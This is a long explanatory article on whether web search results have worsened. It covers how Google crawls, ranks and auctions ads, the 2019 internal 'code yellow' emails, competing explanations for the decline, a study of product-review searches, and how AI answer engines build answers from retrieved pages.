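# Did web search get worse? The evidence, and what it teaches about AI answer engines

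## How search results are produced, paid for and judged

A web search engine is a program that takes a few words from a user, called the query, and returns links to web pages that are likely to help. Google runs the largest one, which by 2020 handled nearly 90% of US search queries. Its closest rival, Microsoft's Bing, handled roughly 6%. Searching is free for users because advertisers pay for it, and Google's advertising revenue grew from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to more than $146 billion in 2021. These figures come from *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2024), an antitrust ruling by the US District Court for the District of Columbia that made public much about how Google works.

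Many people say that search results have got worse. Some blame search companies that earn more from ads than from good results, and others blame a web full of marketing pages. Other people doubt that results have got worse at all. The same dispute now extends to AI answer engines, which retrieve web pages and write one answer from them. To judge these claims, a reader needs to know how search engines produce a results page, who earns money from it, and how people measure its quality.

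### From the web to the results page

Most of the work behind the results for a query such as "best headphones" happens before anyone types it. A program called a crawler downloads web pages from a list of known sites, follows their links to other pages, and repeats. Because pages change, the crawler revisits them, returning to popular sites more often than to obscure ones. The search engine stores the pages in an index, a very large database. According to its guide to how Search works, Google also groups pages with similar content at this stage and picks one from each group to represent the rest. A page missing from the index cannot appear in the results.

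When the query arrives, software corrects the spelling and adds synonyms. It then narrows the index with a quick, rough selection, called retrieval, followed by a slower scoring, called ranking, that decides the order. The District Court reproduced a diagram with approximate numbers: trillions of items exist, the index holds hundreds of billions, retrieval keeps tens of thousands, and the ranking systems score several hundred in detail to find the top ten or so.

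Search engines rank results by combining many signals. One of Google's most powerful, Navboost, uses 13 months of data on which results earlier users clicked after the same query. Newer signals use language models, which work better for queries with little click history, but the court found that they have not replaced Navboost. Google constantly adjusts how it combines these signals. A ranking update is an adjustment that it announces.

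A search results page contains organic results, ads, panels of information on things like flights or restaurants, and sometimes an AI-written summary. Organic results are links that the search engine ranks without payment from the sites, and Google states that no one can pay it for a higher place among them. Text ads look much like organic results apart from the label "Sponsored", while shopping ads show a photograph, a price and a seller. Google's policy allows at most four text ads on a page, not counting shopping ads. Ad load means the number and prominence of all the ads on a page.

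About 80% of Google's queries bring up no search ads, because no advertiser wants to pay to advertise on them. Most of the product searches that people complain about, such as "best headphones", are in the other 20%. A study of product reviews therefore covers a commercially important minority of searches and provides little evidence about the rest.

### Who earns money from one search

In the split second before the page appears, Google runs an auction among the companies that want to advertise to this searcher. Each company sets the most it will pay for a click, but the highest bid does not always win. The District Court gave the formula that Google uses to score text ads:

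LTV = bid × pCTR − β

LTV is the ad's "long-term value", and pCTR is the predicted click-through rate, the estimated chance that a user will click. β stands for "blindness" and approximates how users will engage with ads in future. Suppose one headphone shop bids $2 and has a 10% chance of a click, while another bids $3 and has a 5% chance. Ignoring β, the first scores 0.20 and the second 0.15, so the lower bid wins the top place. The runner-up's bid largely sets the price, after some adjustments by Google, and the winner pays only if someone clicks.

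Now suppose the searcher skips the ads and clicks the first organic result, a review site's list of the year's best headphones. Google earns nothing from that click. The review site can earn money in two ways. It can carry display ads, the banners and videos beside an article, for which advertisers pay per thousand views whether or not anyone clicks. It can also use affiliate links to shops that pay it a commission on clicks or sales. When the commission is on sales, the site earns it only if visitors buy something. An honest reviewer can make a living from either source, but a site earns no commission by telling readers to keep the headphones they have.

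The shop earns its margin on the sale. It has paid Google for an ad or the review site for a referral, or neither if the buyer came directly. These sums are large; Home Depot, an American hardware chain, spends hundreds of millions of dollars on Google ads. Google also sells display ads on other companies' websites, so it may earn some revenue later from a visit that began with an unpaid click.

### Search engine optimisation

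A review site that nobody finds earns nothing from either source, so its owners care a lot about rank. Search engine optimisation (SEO) means changing pages or links to make a page rank higher, whether or not it becomes more useful.

Some of it does make pages more useful. In a guide for website owners on its AI features, Google recommends clear headings, pages that crawlers can reach, less duplicate content, and a layout that works on any device, nearly all of which benefits readers. Google also favours first-hand reviews over summaries of what other sites have published. It warns owners against writing a separate page for every possible wording of a query, which it treats as spam when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers.

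A search for "best headphones" could return two kinds of site. One publisher buys thirty pairs, measures them, and puts the results under sensible headings. Another pastes the same product descriptions into separate pages on headphones for running, jogging and the gym. Both are doing SEO, and the second can easily copy the first's headings, layout and confident tone. The measurements are harder to copy, but ranking software has no direct way to check whether anyone ever wore the headphones.

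### The writing step in an AI answer engine

An AI answer engine keeps the index, retrieval and ranking of a search engine and adds a large language model to write the answer. The model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. On its own, it has no information about events after its training, and it can produce false statements that sound plausible. Supplying it with retrieved pages reduces both problems. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding.

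The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), in its later opinion on remedies in the Google case, recorded a description of how an AI answer engine works from an executive of the AI company Perplexity. The engine takes a question in ordinary language, searches for good sources, extracts passages from them and ranks the passages. A language model then combines them into an answer with citations. Google's systems may also split one question into several searches. For a question about fixing a weedy lawn, Google's examples of these searches are "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Google uses this design in AI Overviews, the summaries it has placed on some ordinary results pages since 2024, and in AI Mode, a separate conversational interface where the answer replaces the list of links.

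The writing step can add errors, since the model can write something that the cited pages do not support. Errors from the earlier search steps remain. A Microsoft witness told the District Court that AI products treat search results as fact, so poor results lead directly to poor answers. Retrieval can also be weaker than in ordinary search. Google grounds its Gemini models with FastSearch, which is faster than full Search but fetches fewer documents and returns lower-quality results.

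### What "quality" can mean

People who argue about search quality often mean different things by it. Relevance means that a page matches the query, and usefulness means that it helps the searcher do what they set out to do. People may also be asking whether a page is true, whether it is spam, or whether it satisfies the searcher. A list of ten headphones may be relevant but useless because its author tested none of them. A page that wrongly says a cheap pair has noise cancelling is relevant but false, and it may still satisfy a searcher who doesn't notice the error until the headphones arrive. Evidence that one of these qualities fell or held steady does not show what happened to the others.

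Google relies heavily on human raters, who follow a long published rulebook. Cyrus Shepard, an SEO practitioner, puts their number at over 10,000. In *Introducing the Google Page Quality Rating Scorecard*, he explains that raters give each page two marks, "Page Quality", which runs from Lowest to Highest, and "Needs Met", which runs from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets. They judge accuracy mostly indirectly, by considering a page's expertise, authority and trustworthiness rather than checking its claims. Google also revises the rulebook. Its *Search Quality Rater Guidelines update* (2023) announced simpler definitions for the Needs Met scale and described none of the changes as major. Even so, ratings from different years may not reflect the same standard.

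### From ratings to one number

Users look at the top results first, so a good page is less useful to them in fifth place than in first. A discounted gain score accounts for this by multiplying each result's rating by a weight that gets smaller further down the list, then adding up the products.

Google's internal quality measure, the IS ("information satisfaction") score, uses weights of this kind. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (Oard, 2023), a set of slides from an expert witness for the plaintiffs, lists them. For a version covering the top five positions, the weights are 1.00, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20, or one divided by the position. The table applies them to two rankings of the same five pages, with invented ratings from 0 to 4 in brackets.

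| Position | Weight | Ranking A | Gain | Ranking B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Tested review (4) | 4.00 | Copied list (1) | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | Forum thread (3) | 1.50 | Tested review (4) | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | Maker's product page (2) | 0.66 | Forum thread (3) | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.25 | Copied list (1) | 0.25 | Maker's product page (2) | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | Spam page (0) | 0.00 | Spam page (0) | 0.00 |
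| Total | | | 6.41 | | 4.49 |

The average rating is 2 in both rankings, but B scores 30% lower because the copied list moved from fourth place to first. Academic researchers usually prefer a gentler discount, with a weight of 1 / log₂(position + 1). With that formula, the totals are 7.32 and 5.89, a loss of 20%. So the size of a measured decline depends partly on the formula.

To score a whole search engine, Google has raters judge the results for a random set of queries from its logs, shown as they appear on a phone but without the search engine's branding. Pandu Nayak, a Google search executive, told the court that removing Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point. *Appendix I*, part of a 2020 inquiry by the UK government's competition authority, reports that Google beat Bing in all 98 of its American tests between 2017 and 2020, by 7.3 points on average. By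 Google's reckoning, a gap of 7 points equals the loss of Wikipedia about twelve times over. That comparison can mislead, since other pages move up when Wikipedia disappears, and the half point partly reflects how well they replace it.

Google's own staff have urged caution about the IS score. Oard quoted an internal document that calls it "an approximation of user utility", and others that say raters may not understand technical queries and tend to undervalue fresh results. His more serious objection was that Google was "teaching to the test". Google tunes several of its ranking systems, including Navboost, on IS ratings, and Bing does not. Google says publicly that ratings do not directly influence ranking. Both can be true because a single low rating does not push a page down, but thousands of ratings together shape the software that ranks every page. Oard was testifying for one side,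 but he adapted his list of these systems from an exhibit by Google's own expert. If he is right, a rising IS score may partly reflect Google getting better at pleasing its raters.

### Side-by-side tests

Raters can also compare two complete results pages and choose the better one. Google used this method in 2008. According to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, it ran 124,942 such experiments in 2023, in which one page included a proposed change and the other did not. The method catches faults that ratings of individual results miss, such as five good results that repeat one another. But it only shows which of two pages is better. A long run of wins over last month's version does not prove that today's page is better than one from ten years ago, because the web and the queries have changed.

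Brand names also sway people. In research that Microsoft gave to the UK government, 42% of desktop users preferred Google's results and 23% preferred Bing's when they could see which was which. With the brands hidden, the figures were 37% and 35%. In Google's own test with 200 British consumers on mobile devices, people preferred Google's results for 21% of queries and Bing's for 1.5%, but judged the two about the same for 77%. Many users would probably not notice a modest change in quality.

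### Why clicks and searches are ambiguous

Search companies also study how real users behave, because raters can only imagine what someone else needs and there are billions of searches to observe. Google ran 16,871 live experiments in 2023. It usually starts by giving a new feature to 0.1% of people, then compares them with a control group on what they click, how many queries they make, how often they abandon a query and how long they take to click.

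Each of these numbers can be interpreted in at least two ways. A click can mean that the page was good or just that its title was tempting. A user who clicks nothing may have given up, or may have found the answer on the results page itself. A user who returns from a page after five seconds may have found it useless, or may have quickly found the phone number they needed.

The number of searches is the most misleading of these measures. Someone who searches for "best headphones" may stop there if the answer is good. If they get a page of copied lists, they may go on to try "best headphones tested" and then "best headphones forum", making three searches instead of one, each with its own ad auction. But people also search more when search works well, because they ask questions they would not have bothered with before. Over time, disappointed users may leave if they know of a better alternative,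 which would lower the count.

AI Overviews show how hard it is to choose between these readings. After Google introduced them, its queries in the United States rose by 1.5% to 2%, and the District Court noted some evidence that users interacted less with organic results. People may have found answers faster and become more curious, or they may have had to ask again. Google reported that people who use AI Overviews search more and are more satisfied, which supports the first explanation, but people who like a feature are also the most likely to use it. Revenue is not a reliable guide either, because Google's revenue barely changed in a 2020 experiment with deliberately worse results.

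## Three explanations of why people say search got worse

### Incentives: what a search company gains from ads

The worry that advertising spoils search is older than Google the company. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998) describes a prototype of Google that Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page built at Stanford University. In an appendix, "Advertising and Mixed Motives", they wrote that the goals of an advertising business do not always match the goal of good search. One of the prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They argued that a search engine that took money for phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They noted that people need fewer ads when the search engine is better, and they expected ad-funded engines to favour advertisers over users.

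Google began selling ads two years later. A conflict of interest does not have to make results worse, because a search engine that annoys its users can lose them. Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital-rights campaigner, has tried to explain when a company can take that risk. He calls the decay of online platforms "enshittification". In his account, a platform first treats its users well, then treats them badly to benefit its business customers, and finally treats the business customers badly too and keeps the gains for itself. Michigan Public's *A theory why the internet is going down the toilet* (2025) applies the idea to Google as a middleman between searchers (the users) and advertisers (the business customers).

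In *The specific process by which Google enshittified its search* (2024), a post on his blog, Doctorow argues that Google's managers were always tempted to profit by making search worse, but that four restraints on them have weakened. He compares the temptation to a lever that every chief executive pulls every morning. Four things can stop it from moving: competitors, regulators, tools such as ad blockers that let users undo a change, and employees who refuse to go along. Google's staff once forced it to drop a censored search engine for China, but the company later laid off 12,000 workers. Its deals to be the default search engine on iPhones, Samsung phones and the Firefox browser meant that it had little to fear from unhappy users. Doctorow calls this being "too big to care", a phrase he borrows from Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission.

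In this explanation, search got worse when Google's growth slowed. Washington Monthly (2025) quotes Doctorow's book on the subject: "once Google stopped growing, it started squeezing". Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, argues similarly in a passage reproduced in *Suckage begins here* (2024) that companies that dominate a new market let others share in its gains while it grows, then turn to extraction when growth slows. "Growth" here must mean growth in users and searches, because Google's advertising revenue kept rising long after the events these critics describe.

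In *The Man Who Killed Google Search* (2024), Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry, argued that Google's advertising and finance executives made search worse to earn more money, beginning in February 2019. He sides with Ben Gomes, a Google veteran who ran search at the time, and blames Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran ads and replaced Gomes as head of search in 2020. Zitron based his argument on internal emails that came out in the federal antitrust case against Google.

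### What the 2019 emails show

The US Department of Justice (2023) posted the emails among its trial exhibits. They begin with a dispute on 1 February 2019, when finance staff wanted the search team to raise its targets for daily desktop users in the United States and Germany by a few million. Shashi Thakur, a search engineering executive, refused to commit to a precise number because he had no "knob to tune" that would produce one. He wrote to Gomes and to Nick Fox, another search executive: "There was a good reason our founders separated search from ads."

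In the thread that followed, which ends with Gomes's reply of 6 February, Fox compared Google to a factory whose revenue is price times quantity. In his account, the ads team worked on the price and complained that the search team was not doing enough about the quantity, meaning the number of searches. Fox thought the search team's approach was the right one. He noted that the ads team's approach "yields things like 2.5 screens of ads on mobile queries", along with strong revenue growth.

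Thakur answered by comparing search to a shopping mall. Each store is a user's task, each product they look at is a query, and each purchase is a click on an ad. His team wanted people to come back to the mall often but finish quickly in each store, which could mean fewer queries. He said that "we cannot finely optimize for queries unless we abandon work on efficient journeys". At the time, Google was about to set a company goal of raising commercial queries by 2% in 2019. Fox wanted to keep that goal but said the changes should be reasonable and look good on other measures.

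On 5 February Jerry Dischler, a senior ads executive, and a colleague declared a "code yellow", Google's term for an internal emergency. Darin Fisher, of Google's Chrome browser team, forwarded their announcement to Gomes. Dischler and his colleague gave three causes for weak search revenue: queries were growing much more slowly than forecast, especially on desktop computers; new ad products were slightly behind schedule; and some advertisers and industries were spending less. They asked the search and Chrome teams to find out why query growth was slow. They also asked recipients to keep the message private, because Google prided itself on not making its teams worry about revenue.

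Gomes objected the next morning. He was fine with his team investigating lost queries, but not lost revenue. He wrote that search was "getting too close to the money" and that he feared growth was "all we are thinking about". He had already written in a November 2018 email, before the emergency, that growth was the right aim but that Google had to turn it into a benefit for users first.

The emergency lasted seven weeks. *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (Bloomberg, in The Star, 2023) describes how it ended. Raghavan praised the engineers who had rescued revenue but complained that "query softness" continued and would need "drastic steps". In an angry draft reply, Gomes wrote that he could easily raise the number of queries for a while "in user negative ways", such as turning off spelling correction or ranking improvements. He also complained that most new search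 staff had gone into growth projects, and he worried that research was getting too little investment.

Gomes showed the draft to colleagues but never sent it to Raghavan. He testified that he had been describing "things we would never do". The two men later met and agreed to use the number of groups of related queries as a measure, instead of the number of individual queries. That would remove some of the reward for making people search repeatedly for one answer.

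The pressure returned within weeks. In May 2019, Dischler told colleagues that queries were still below plan and that another missed target would hurt the share price. He asked whether it was "worth reconsidering a rollback". The thread concerns a change to Chrome's address bar that had been live for seven months, though critics often think he meant rolling back improvements to search ranking. Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, had found that undoing the address bar change would increase queries. He also wrote that everyone agreed this would be worse for users, some of whom had noticed the test version and reported it as a bug. He offered other changes instead, and the thread ends without a final decision.

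One line in Dischler's email does concern the results page. He wrote that the search team was helping the ads team speed up a new mobile layout that would be "very revenue positive". The same month, according to Zitron, Google replaced the green "Ad" label on its mobile results with a small black one, which made ads look more like organic results. Dischler did not describe the layout, so it is unclear whether he meant this redesign.

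The emails show that ads and finance executives pressed the search team for more queries, that search executives pushed back, and that the search team sped up at least one launch that would help revenue. They contain no order to make organic results worse. On his blog Pluralistic, Doctorow writes that Google "deliberately chose to worsen search quality" so that people would need more queries and see more ads. Gomes's unsent draft shows he understood how someone could do that, but he raised the possibility to reject it.

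Staff continued to worry after Raghavan took charge of search. In a June 2020 chat, Paul Haahr, a senior ranking engineer, wrote that he worried less about favours for individual advertisers than about pressure to hold back changes that were "good for users but bad for revenue". He thought Raghavan and Sridhar Ramaswamy, an earlier head of ads, had resisted such pressure well, but he did not like depending on individuals rather than rules. A colleague in the chat asked for its history to be switched off, so the public record of these discussions is probably incomplete.

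Ramaswamy had left by then to co-found Neeva, a search engine without ads. In a text held by the Nebraska Attorney General's Office, Neeva argued that advertising leads to "ever-increasing ad-load" and that having only one or two viable search engines in most countries makes the problem worse.

### Google's reply to Zitron

To connect the emails to worse results, Zitron pointed to a ranking update that Google released in March 2019, shortly before the code yellow ended. Some sites that earlier updates had pushed down rose again. He inferred that Google had reversed its own quality improvements to increase queries, though he wrote that he was "guessing".

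Google called this "baseless speculation" in a statement Zitron quotes in *In Response To Google* (2024). Google said the update was meant to improve results, like all such updates, and had not rolled back its protection against spam. It also repeated that its ad systems do not affect organic results. Zitron answered with an analysis by Sistrix, a company that sells SEO tools, which found that 75% of the sites that gained from the update had lost rankings in the 2018 updates. A reversal would produce this pattern, but so would correcting earlier updates that had demoted some good sites by mistake. One of the trade journalists Zitron cites thought a true rollback "highly unlikely".

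The two sides disagree about whether Google keeps ads separate from search, but they are partly talking about different things. Dischler testified that the team responsible for organic results takes no data from the ads team. Zitron replied that ads executives had nonetheless pressured the search team. Both can be right, because Google can keep advertisers' payments out of its ranking software while its executives argue over which projects get staff, which layouts launch first, and how many queries the company needs this quarter.

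### Web pollution: the pages available to retrieve

The second explanation is that the fault lies outside the search company, in web pollution. This means that the pages available to any search engine have become worse. If nobody publishes careful tests of headphones any more, no search engine can return one.

The argument starts with affiliate commissions. Suppose a page at the top of the results for "best headphones" gets 10,000 visitors a month, 3% of them buy a pair through its affiliate links, and each sale earns the site $6. The page makes $1,800 a month. If it ranked lower and got only 100 visitors, it would make $18. (These numbers are invented.) The site's income depends almost entirely on its position, which depends on what ranking software can detect.

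Now suppose that buying and testing thirty pairs costs $5,000, and rewriting other people's reviews costs $50. The testing is worth paying for only if it brings in more visitors or persuades more of them to buy. Searchers can't tell from the title whether the writer did the testing, and the ranking software can't detect it either, so the owner may gain more by spending the $5,000 on a hundred rewritten pages or on getting other sites to link to them. The owner also earns a smaller commission if the reviewer honestly concludes that the $40 pair is as good as the $300 pair.

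This also drives out good pages. Each copied list on the results page takes visitors from the tester, who has higher costs to cover than the copier. Some testers give up and others start copying, which leaves the engine with fewer good pages to find. AI-written text lowers the copier's costs further. Sites that rely on display ads for income face the same pressure.

Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said at a conference that Google used to be a "great patron" of the web because it took in pages and sent readers back to them (Fortune, 2025). He said AI answer engines now make it harder for sites to get visitors. If he is right, writers lose part of their reward even when their pages are good enough for an answer engine to use.

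A dominant search engine attracts most of the manipulation. In the United States, an SEO trick that works on Google reaches about fifteen times as many searches as one that works only on Bing. Thousands of people therefore have a reason to study how Google ranks pages, while few would put the same effort into Bing. After each Google ranking update, they can compare the sites that rose with those that fell and copy the ones that rose. A smaller engine with a different ranking method may escape some of these tricks, but it still has to choose from the same spam-filled web.

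Doctorow rejects this as an excuse. In WNYC Studios' *It's Not Just You*, he points to a tiny company that, he says, gets better results out of Google's own index. If "eight guys in a garage" can do it, he argues, then Google could too, and its poor results are "a choice". The comparison is good in principle, because both companies draw on the same index. But almost nobody designs pages to fool the small company's ranking method. If Google adopted that method, SEO practitioners would start looking for ways to exploit it.

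### No general decline: better results, higher expectations

Google denies that its results have got worse. In its closing brief after the antitrust trial, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality Continues To Improve* (2024), it told the court that its quality had "continuously improved" over twenty-five years. It also said it sets a yearly goal for raising its IS score, its main internal measure of quality, which is based on human ratings. Google had a strong reason to argue this, because the government had accused it of using its monopoly to let quality decline. The IS score also has the weakness that Oard described, since Google tunes its ranking systems on the same kind of ratings.

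Google's head of search, Liz Reid, made a similar claim about clicks in 2025, saying that their average quality had risen. She counted a click as good when the user did not quickly return to the results. Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* quotes her statement and complains that she left other terms, such as "relatively stable" traffic, unexplained.

Ryan Moulton, who has worked on Google's ranking for more than 18 years, made the case more informally in May 2025, in posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable. He wrote them partly to dispute how a court had read one of his experiments. He wrote that people have been saying Google has got worse "non stop for 20 years". He thought this was mostly because their expectations keep rising, though he granted there was "substantial truth to individual complaints".

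Rising expectations can produce complaints even while results improve. In 2005, someone looking for headphones might have been pleased to find any page that compared several models. Today the same person may be disappointed by that page because they expect a tested, current recommendation that suits their budget and ears. People also try harder questions as they learn what search can do, so they see more failures. Complaints are therefore weak evidence of whether the results for a fixed set of questions got better or worse.

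When asked about the decline that people report, Moulton blamed "both higher expectations and a declining internet", and wrote that "the market for actually writing content has basically disappeared". So an engineer who defends Google's ranking accepts much of the pollution argument, but he rejects the claim that Google made results worse for money.

He also wrote that a firewall between search and ads keeps people who work on search from seeing revenue numbers. He had set up experiments on search quality himself and never learned how they affected ad revenue. This is good evidence that ordinary ranking engineers do not tune results for money, since they lack the figures to do so. It is weaker evidence about senior executives, because Gomes and Fox, who ran search, both knew a great deal about revenue in February 2019.

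### What each explanation predicts

These explanations differ on which engines, queries and years should look worst. In the table, a baseline engine is a simple, openly documented search engine that researchers run on a stored copy of the web. It earns nothing from ads, and nobody optimises pages for it.

| | Incentives | Web pollution | No general decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Other engines** | Google gets worse; ad-free engines and a baseline engine hold up on the same web | Every engine gets worse, and Google may suffer most as the main target of SEO | No engine shows a lasting fall on a fixed test |
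| **Type of query** | Worst where advertisers pay for clicks | Worst where pages earn commissions or display-ad money | No consistent gap; complaints follow expectations |
| **Timing** | A fall after 2019 for Zitron, or as competition and other restraints weakened for Doctorow | A gradual fall as SEO spreads and copying gets cheaper, with brief recoveries after ranking updates | Complaints at all times, with no turning point in measured quality |

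The first row doesn't clearly separate two possible causes. Google could do worse than a small engine because it pursues ad revenue or because SEO practitioners target it. Comparing Google with a baseline engine has the same problem, since tricks that work on Google may not work on the baseline. A decline in every engine at once would be more informative, because Google's management could hardly have caused it alone, except by funding low-quality pages through the ads Google sells on other people's sites.

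Product searches are also a poor way to tell the first two explanations apart. "Best headphones" attracts both shopping ads and affiliate sites, so both explanations predict worse results. Other queries would make a better test. Recipe searches attract few search ads, but many recipe sites depend on display ads for income, so a decline there would point towards pollution. Searches for a local plumber or a divorce lawyer attract expensive ads but few commission-funded reviews, so a decline there would point towards the search company, especially if the organic results were the same but further down the page.

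Timing can also distinguish Zitron's explanation from Doctorow's. Google moved Raghavan out of the top search job in 2024, and Zitron marked the change with *Requiem for Raghavan*. If the main problem was who ran search, results should have begun to recover under new leadership. A new head of search would change little if Doctorow is right that restraints on the company matter more than the people in charge. But Google introduced AI Overviews the same year, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of the two changes.

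These explanations can all be true at once. For example, Gomes's complaint about staffing suggests that a company that moves engineers from research to growth may fall behind the people who manipulate its rankings, even if no one decides to make results worse. Google's average quality could rise in the meantime, since most of its queries bring up no ads and many of those offer little affiliate revenue. Someone looking for headphones could still be worse off, even if every organic result were as good as before, because they would first have to scroll past two and a half screens of ads.

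## Whether search results have measurably worsened

To measure a decline, researchers have to run the same queries on the same search engine on at least two dates and judge the results by the same standard. Hardly anyone outside the search companies has done this. Most old results pages are gone because few people saved them, and nobody can still run queries on Google's 2015 software. Two research teams have published large studies that repeated searches over time. Others compared engines on a single date, and survey companies have asked users what they think.

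### A year of product searches

The best-known study, *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024), covers the kind of query that people complain about most. The researchers collected results for 7,392 queries made up of the word "best" and a product category, including "best headphones" and rarer ones such as "best anvils". They took the categories from two public lists, one of them Google's, and removed things that people rarely choose from reviews, such as live animals and aeroplanes.

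For each query, they saved the top 20 organic results from each of Bing, DuckDuckGo, and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. DuckDuckGo's results were so similar to Bing's that the two hardly count as separate engines. The team first collected results on 24 August 2022, then did so about every two weeks from 26 October 2022 to 19 September 2023. Google released eleven substantial ranking updates in that time.

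The team also ran the queries through a baseline engine, ChatNoir, which searches a stored copy of the 200 million most popular web pages, part of the ClueWeb22 collection. ChatNoir uses a decades-old formula to rank pages by how well their words match the query. The researchers counted a page as using affiliate marketing if it linked to any of nine large affiliate networks. They identified reviews by looking for phrases such as "top picks" in the headings, a method that was right for 79% of the pages they checked by hand.

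| Source of the pages | Pages with affiliate links | Pages that look like reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 54% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% |
| ChatNoir (baseline engine) | 18% | 39% |
| The stored web as a whole | 2.35% | 7% |

Some of the gap between 29% and 2.35% is expected because most web pages have nothing to do with choosing a product. Any engine that returns relevant results for "best headphones" should return a far higher share of affiliate pages than a random sample of the web contains. ChatNoir is a fairer comparison, though it found fewer reviews than Google did. Dividing each engine's affiliate share by its review share gives about 0.54 for Google, 0.46 for ChatNoir and 0.71 for Bing. This correction is rough because some pages with affiliate links are not reviews. Still, much of the difference between Google and the baseline may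 come from Google being better at finding what the searcher asked for. Bevendorff and colleagues list that among several possible explanations, and the comparison alone can't establish the cause.

A site can earn affiliate commissions and still be classed by the researchers as an authentic review site, as Wirecutter, the New York Times's product-testing site, is. To judge quality more directly, two of the researchers sorted the most frequent sites by hand. Of 45 sites that Google returned often, they labelled four as spam, seven as review farms, which publish low-effort product lists with a little editorial content, and only one as an authentic review site. Bing did worse, with 14 spam sites out of 62, and DuckDuckGo had 19 out of 62. When the two judges disagreed about whether a site was a magazine or a review farm, they gave it the benefit of the doubt.

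### What the link between rank and affiliate links means

Pages nearer the top carried more affiliate links. The researchers averaged the number of links across all pages at each rank, from first to twentieth, and the averages fall in almost a straight line, with a correlation of −0.99. Pages nearer the top were also longer, easier to read and more repetitive.

Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average, with a correlation of −0.99, but that figure describes twenty averages rather than individual pages. In an invented example, pages in first place might have anywhere from 0 to 40 affiliate links and average six, while pages in twentieth place have the same range and average three. The averages could correlate perfectly with rank, yet the number of links on one page would be almost useless for predicting its position. When the researchers tried to predict rank from affiliate links,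 the correlation weakened to −0.62, and they concluded that the links alone cannot predict where a page will rank.

The pattern also has an innocent explanation. Pages nearer the top were more likely to be reviews, with a correlation almost as strong, and reviews tend to carry affiliate links. An engine that correctly treated "best headphones" as a request for reviews would produce the same pattern even if it ignored everything else about the pages. The figures for page quality are harder to explain this way. Review pages with affiliate links had the least varied vocabulary of any group, and every page the team inspected that had more than 100 affiliate links came from a spam site.

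### How the results changed during the year

Bevendorff and colleagues set out three patterns they might find over time. Spam would keep rising if search engines were losing to SEO, keep falling if they were winning, and rise and fall repeatedly if each side kept adapting to the other. They judged continual adaptation by both sides the most likely explanation of what they saw.

Pages with the most affiliate links became much less common in Google's results after two updates in August and September 2022 and again after one in February 2023, then slightly less common after another in April. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly regained their places. Spam sites often disappeared from the results within two weeks of an update. Many had started as ordinary-looking review sites and then switched to publishing Amazon listings in bulk, and some were older sites that somebody had probably bought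 or hijacked. A few of the bigger ones appeared in several consecutive data collections, disappeared after an update, and later returned.

Affiliate spam on Google eased over the whole period. In the last two collections, from the end of August 2023, Google also began ranking some affiliate pages lower. Until then, each step down the results was associated with about 0.20 fewer affiliate links per page, and that figure fell to 0.07. Bing started out worse but improved more. Its 95th percentile, the number of links that only 5% of pages exceed, fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. The researchers could not tell whether Bing had cracked down on spam or whether Google's updates had driven spam sites out of business, which would also have removed them from Bing's results.

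The size of Google's improvement is uncertain. Its largest drop falls between the collections of 24 August and 26 October 2022, and the only results from before the two updates are from 24 August. If Google's results were unusually bad that day, the improvement would look larger than it was.

Results on every engine got worse by one measure, the type-token ratio, which fell throughout the year. This ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The best headphones are the best" has six words, four of them different, so its ratio is 0.67. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded from the decline that overall quality may not have improved, even though some of the spam had gone. They suspected that AI-written text contributed but did not test for it.

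This ratio is a weak measure of quality because it falls as a text gets longer and common words recur. A thorough review of thirty headphones will usually score lower than a hasty review of two. The researchers also say the ratio fell for the average page, but their chart plots the 95th percentile, which reflects the pages with the most varied vocabulary. The fall is a reason to look more closely at the pages, but someone would have to read a sample from each date to learn whether the advice got worse.

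### From the paper to the headlines

Bevendorff and colleagues found less affiliate spam on Google at the end of the period they measured than at the start, although the text had become more repetitive. Those results are closer to the opposite of headlines such as 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find*, which are all that many people know of the research.

The researchers' wording encouraged the misreading. They write in the abstract that the majority of search results use affiliate marketing, a line that 404 Media quoted, but they measured shares between 29% and 42%. They also write that search engines "seem to lose the cat-and-mouse game that is SEO spam". Gizmodo repeated that phrase but also reported that Google had improved during the year and had done much better than Bing and DuckDuckGo. Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is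 getting worse* came closest to the paper by comparing the pattern to Whac-A-Mole, in which results get better, then worse, then better again.

Google objected in a statement to Fortune (2024) that the study "looked narrowly at product review content" and did not reflect the billions of queries it handles each day. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who cites the study as evidence of a general improvement. The study's dates are a more serious problem for the dispute about Google's motives. The researchers first collected results more than three years after the 2019 emergency that Zitron blames, so they could not have detected a decline in 2019 or 2020. If results were already bad by August 2022, the study would have recorded only later changes.

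They also left out ads and did not ask any searchers whether the results helped them. The programmer Dan Luu did count ads in an informal test for a blog post. He put six everyday queries, such as "download youtube videos" and "ad blocker", to five search engines and ChatGPT with his ad blocker turned off. If four ads appeared above the first organic result, he counted that result as fifth. He rated none of Google's six results pages better than "Bad", and some of them led to scams. Marginalia, a search engine built by one person, did better than any of the large ones.

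Luu graded only six queries, by himself and on one date, so his results cannot establish a trend, and he relies on memory when he says such searches used to work better. But what he graded was closer to what a searcher sees than what Bevendorff and colleagues measured. If a search engine had added two screens of ads above the same twenty organic results, his grades would have fallen, while every figure in their study would have stayed the same.

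### Searches that have little to do with shopping

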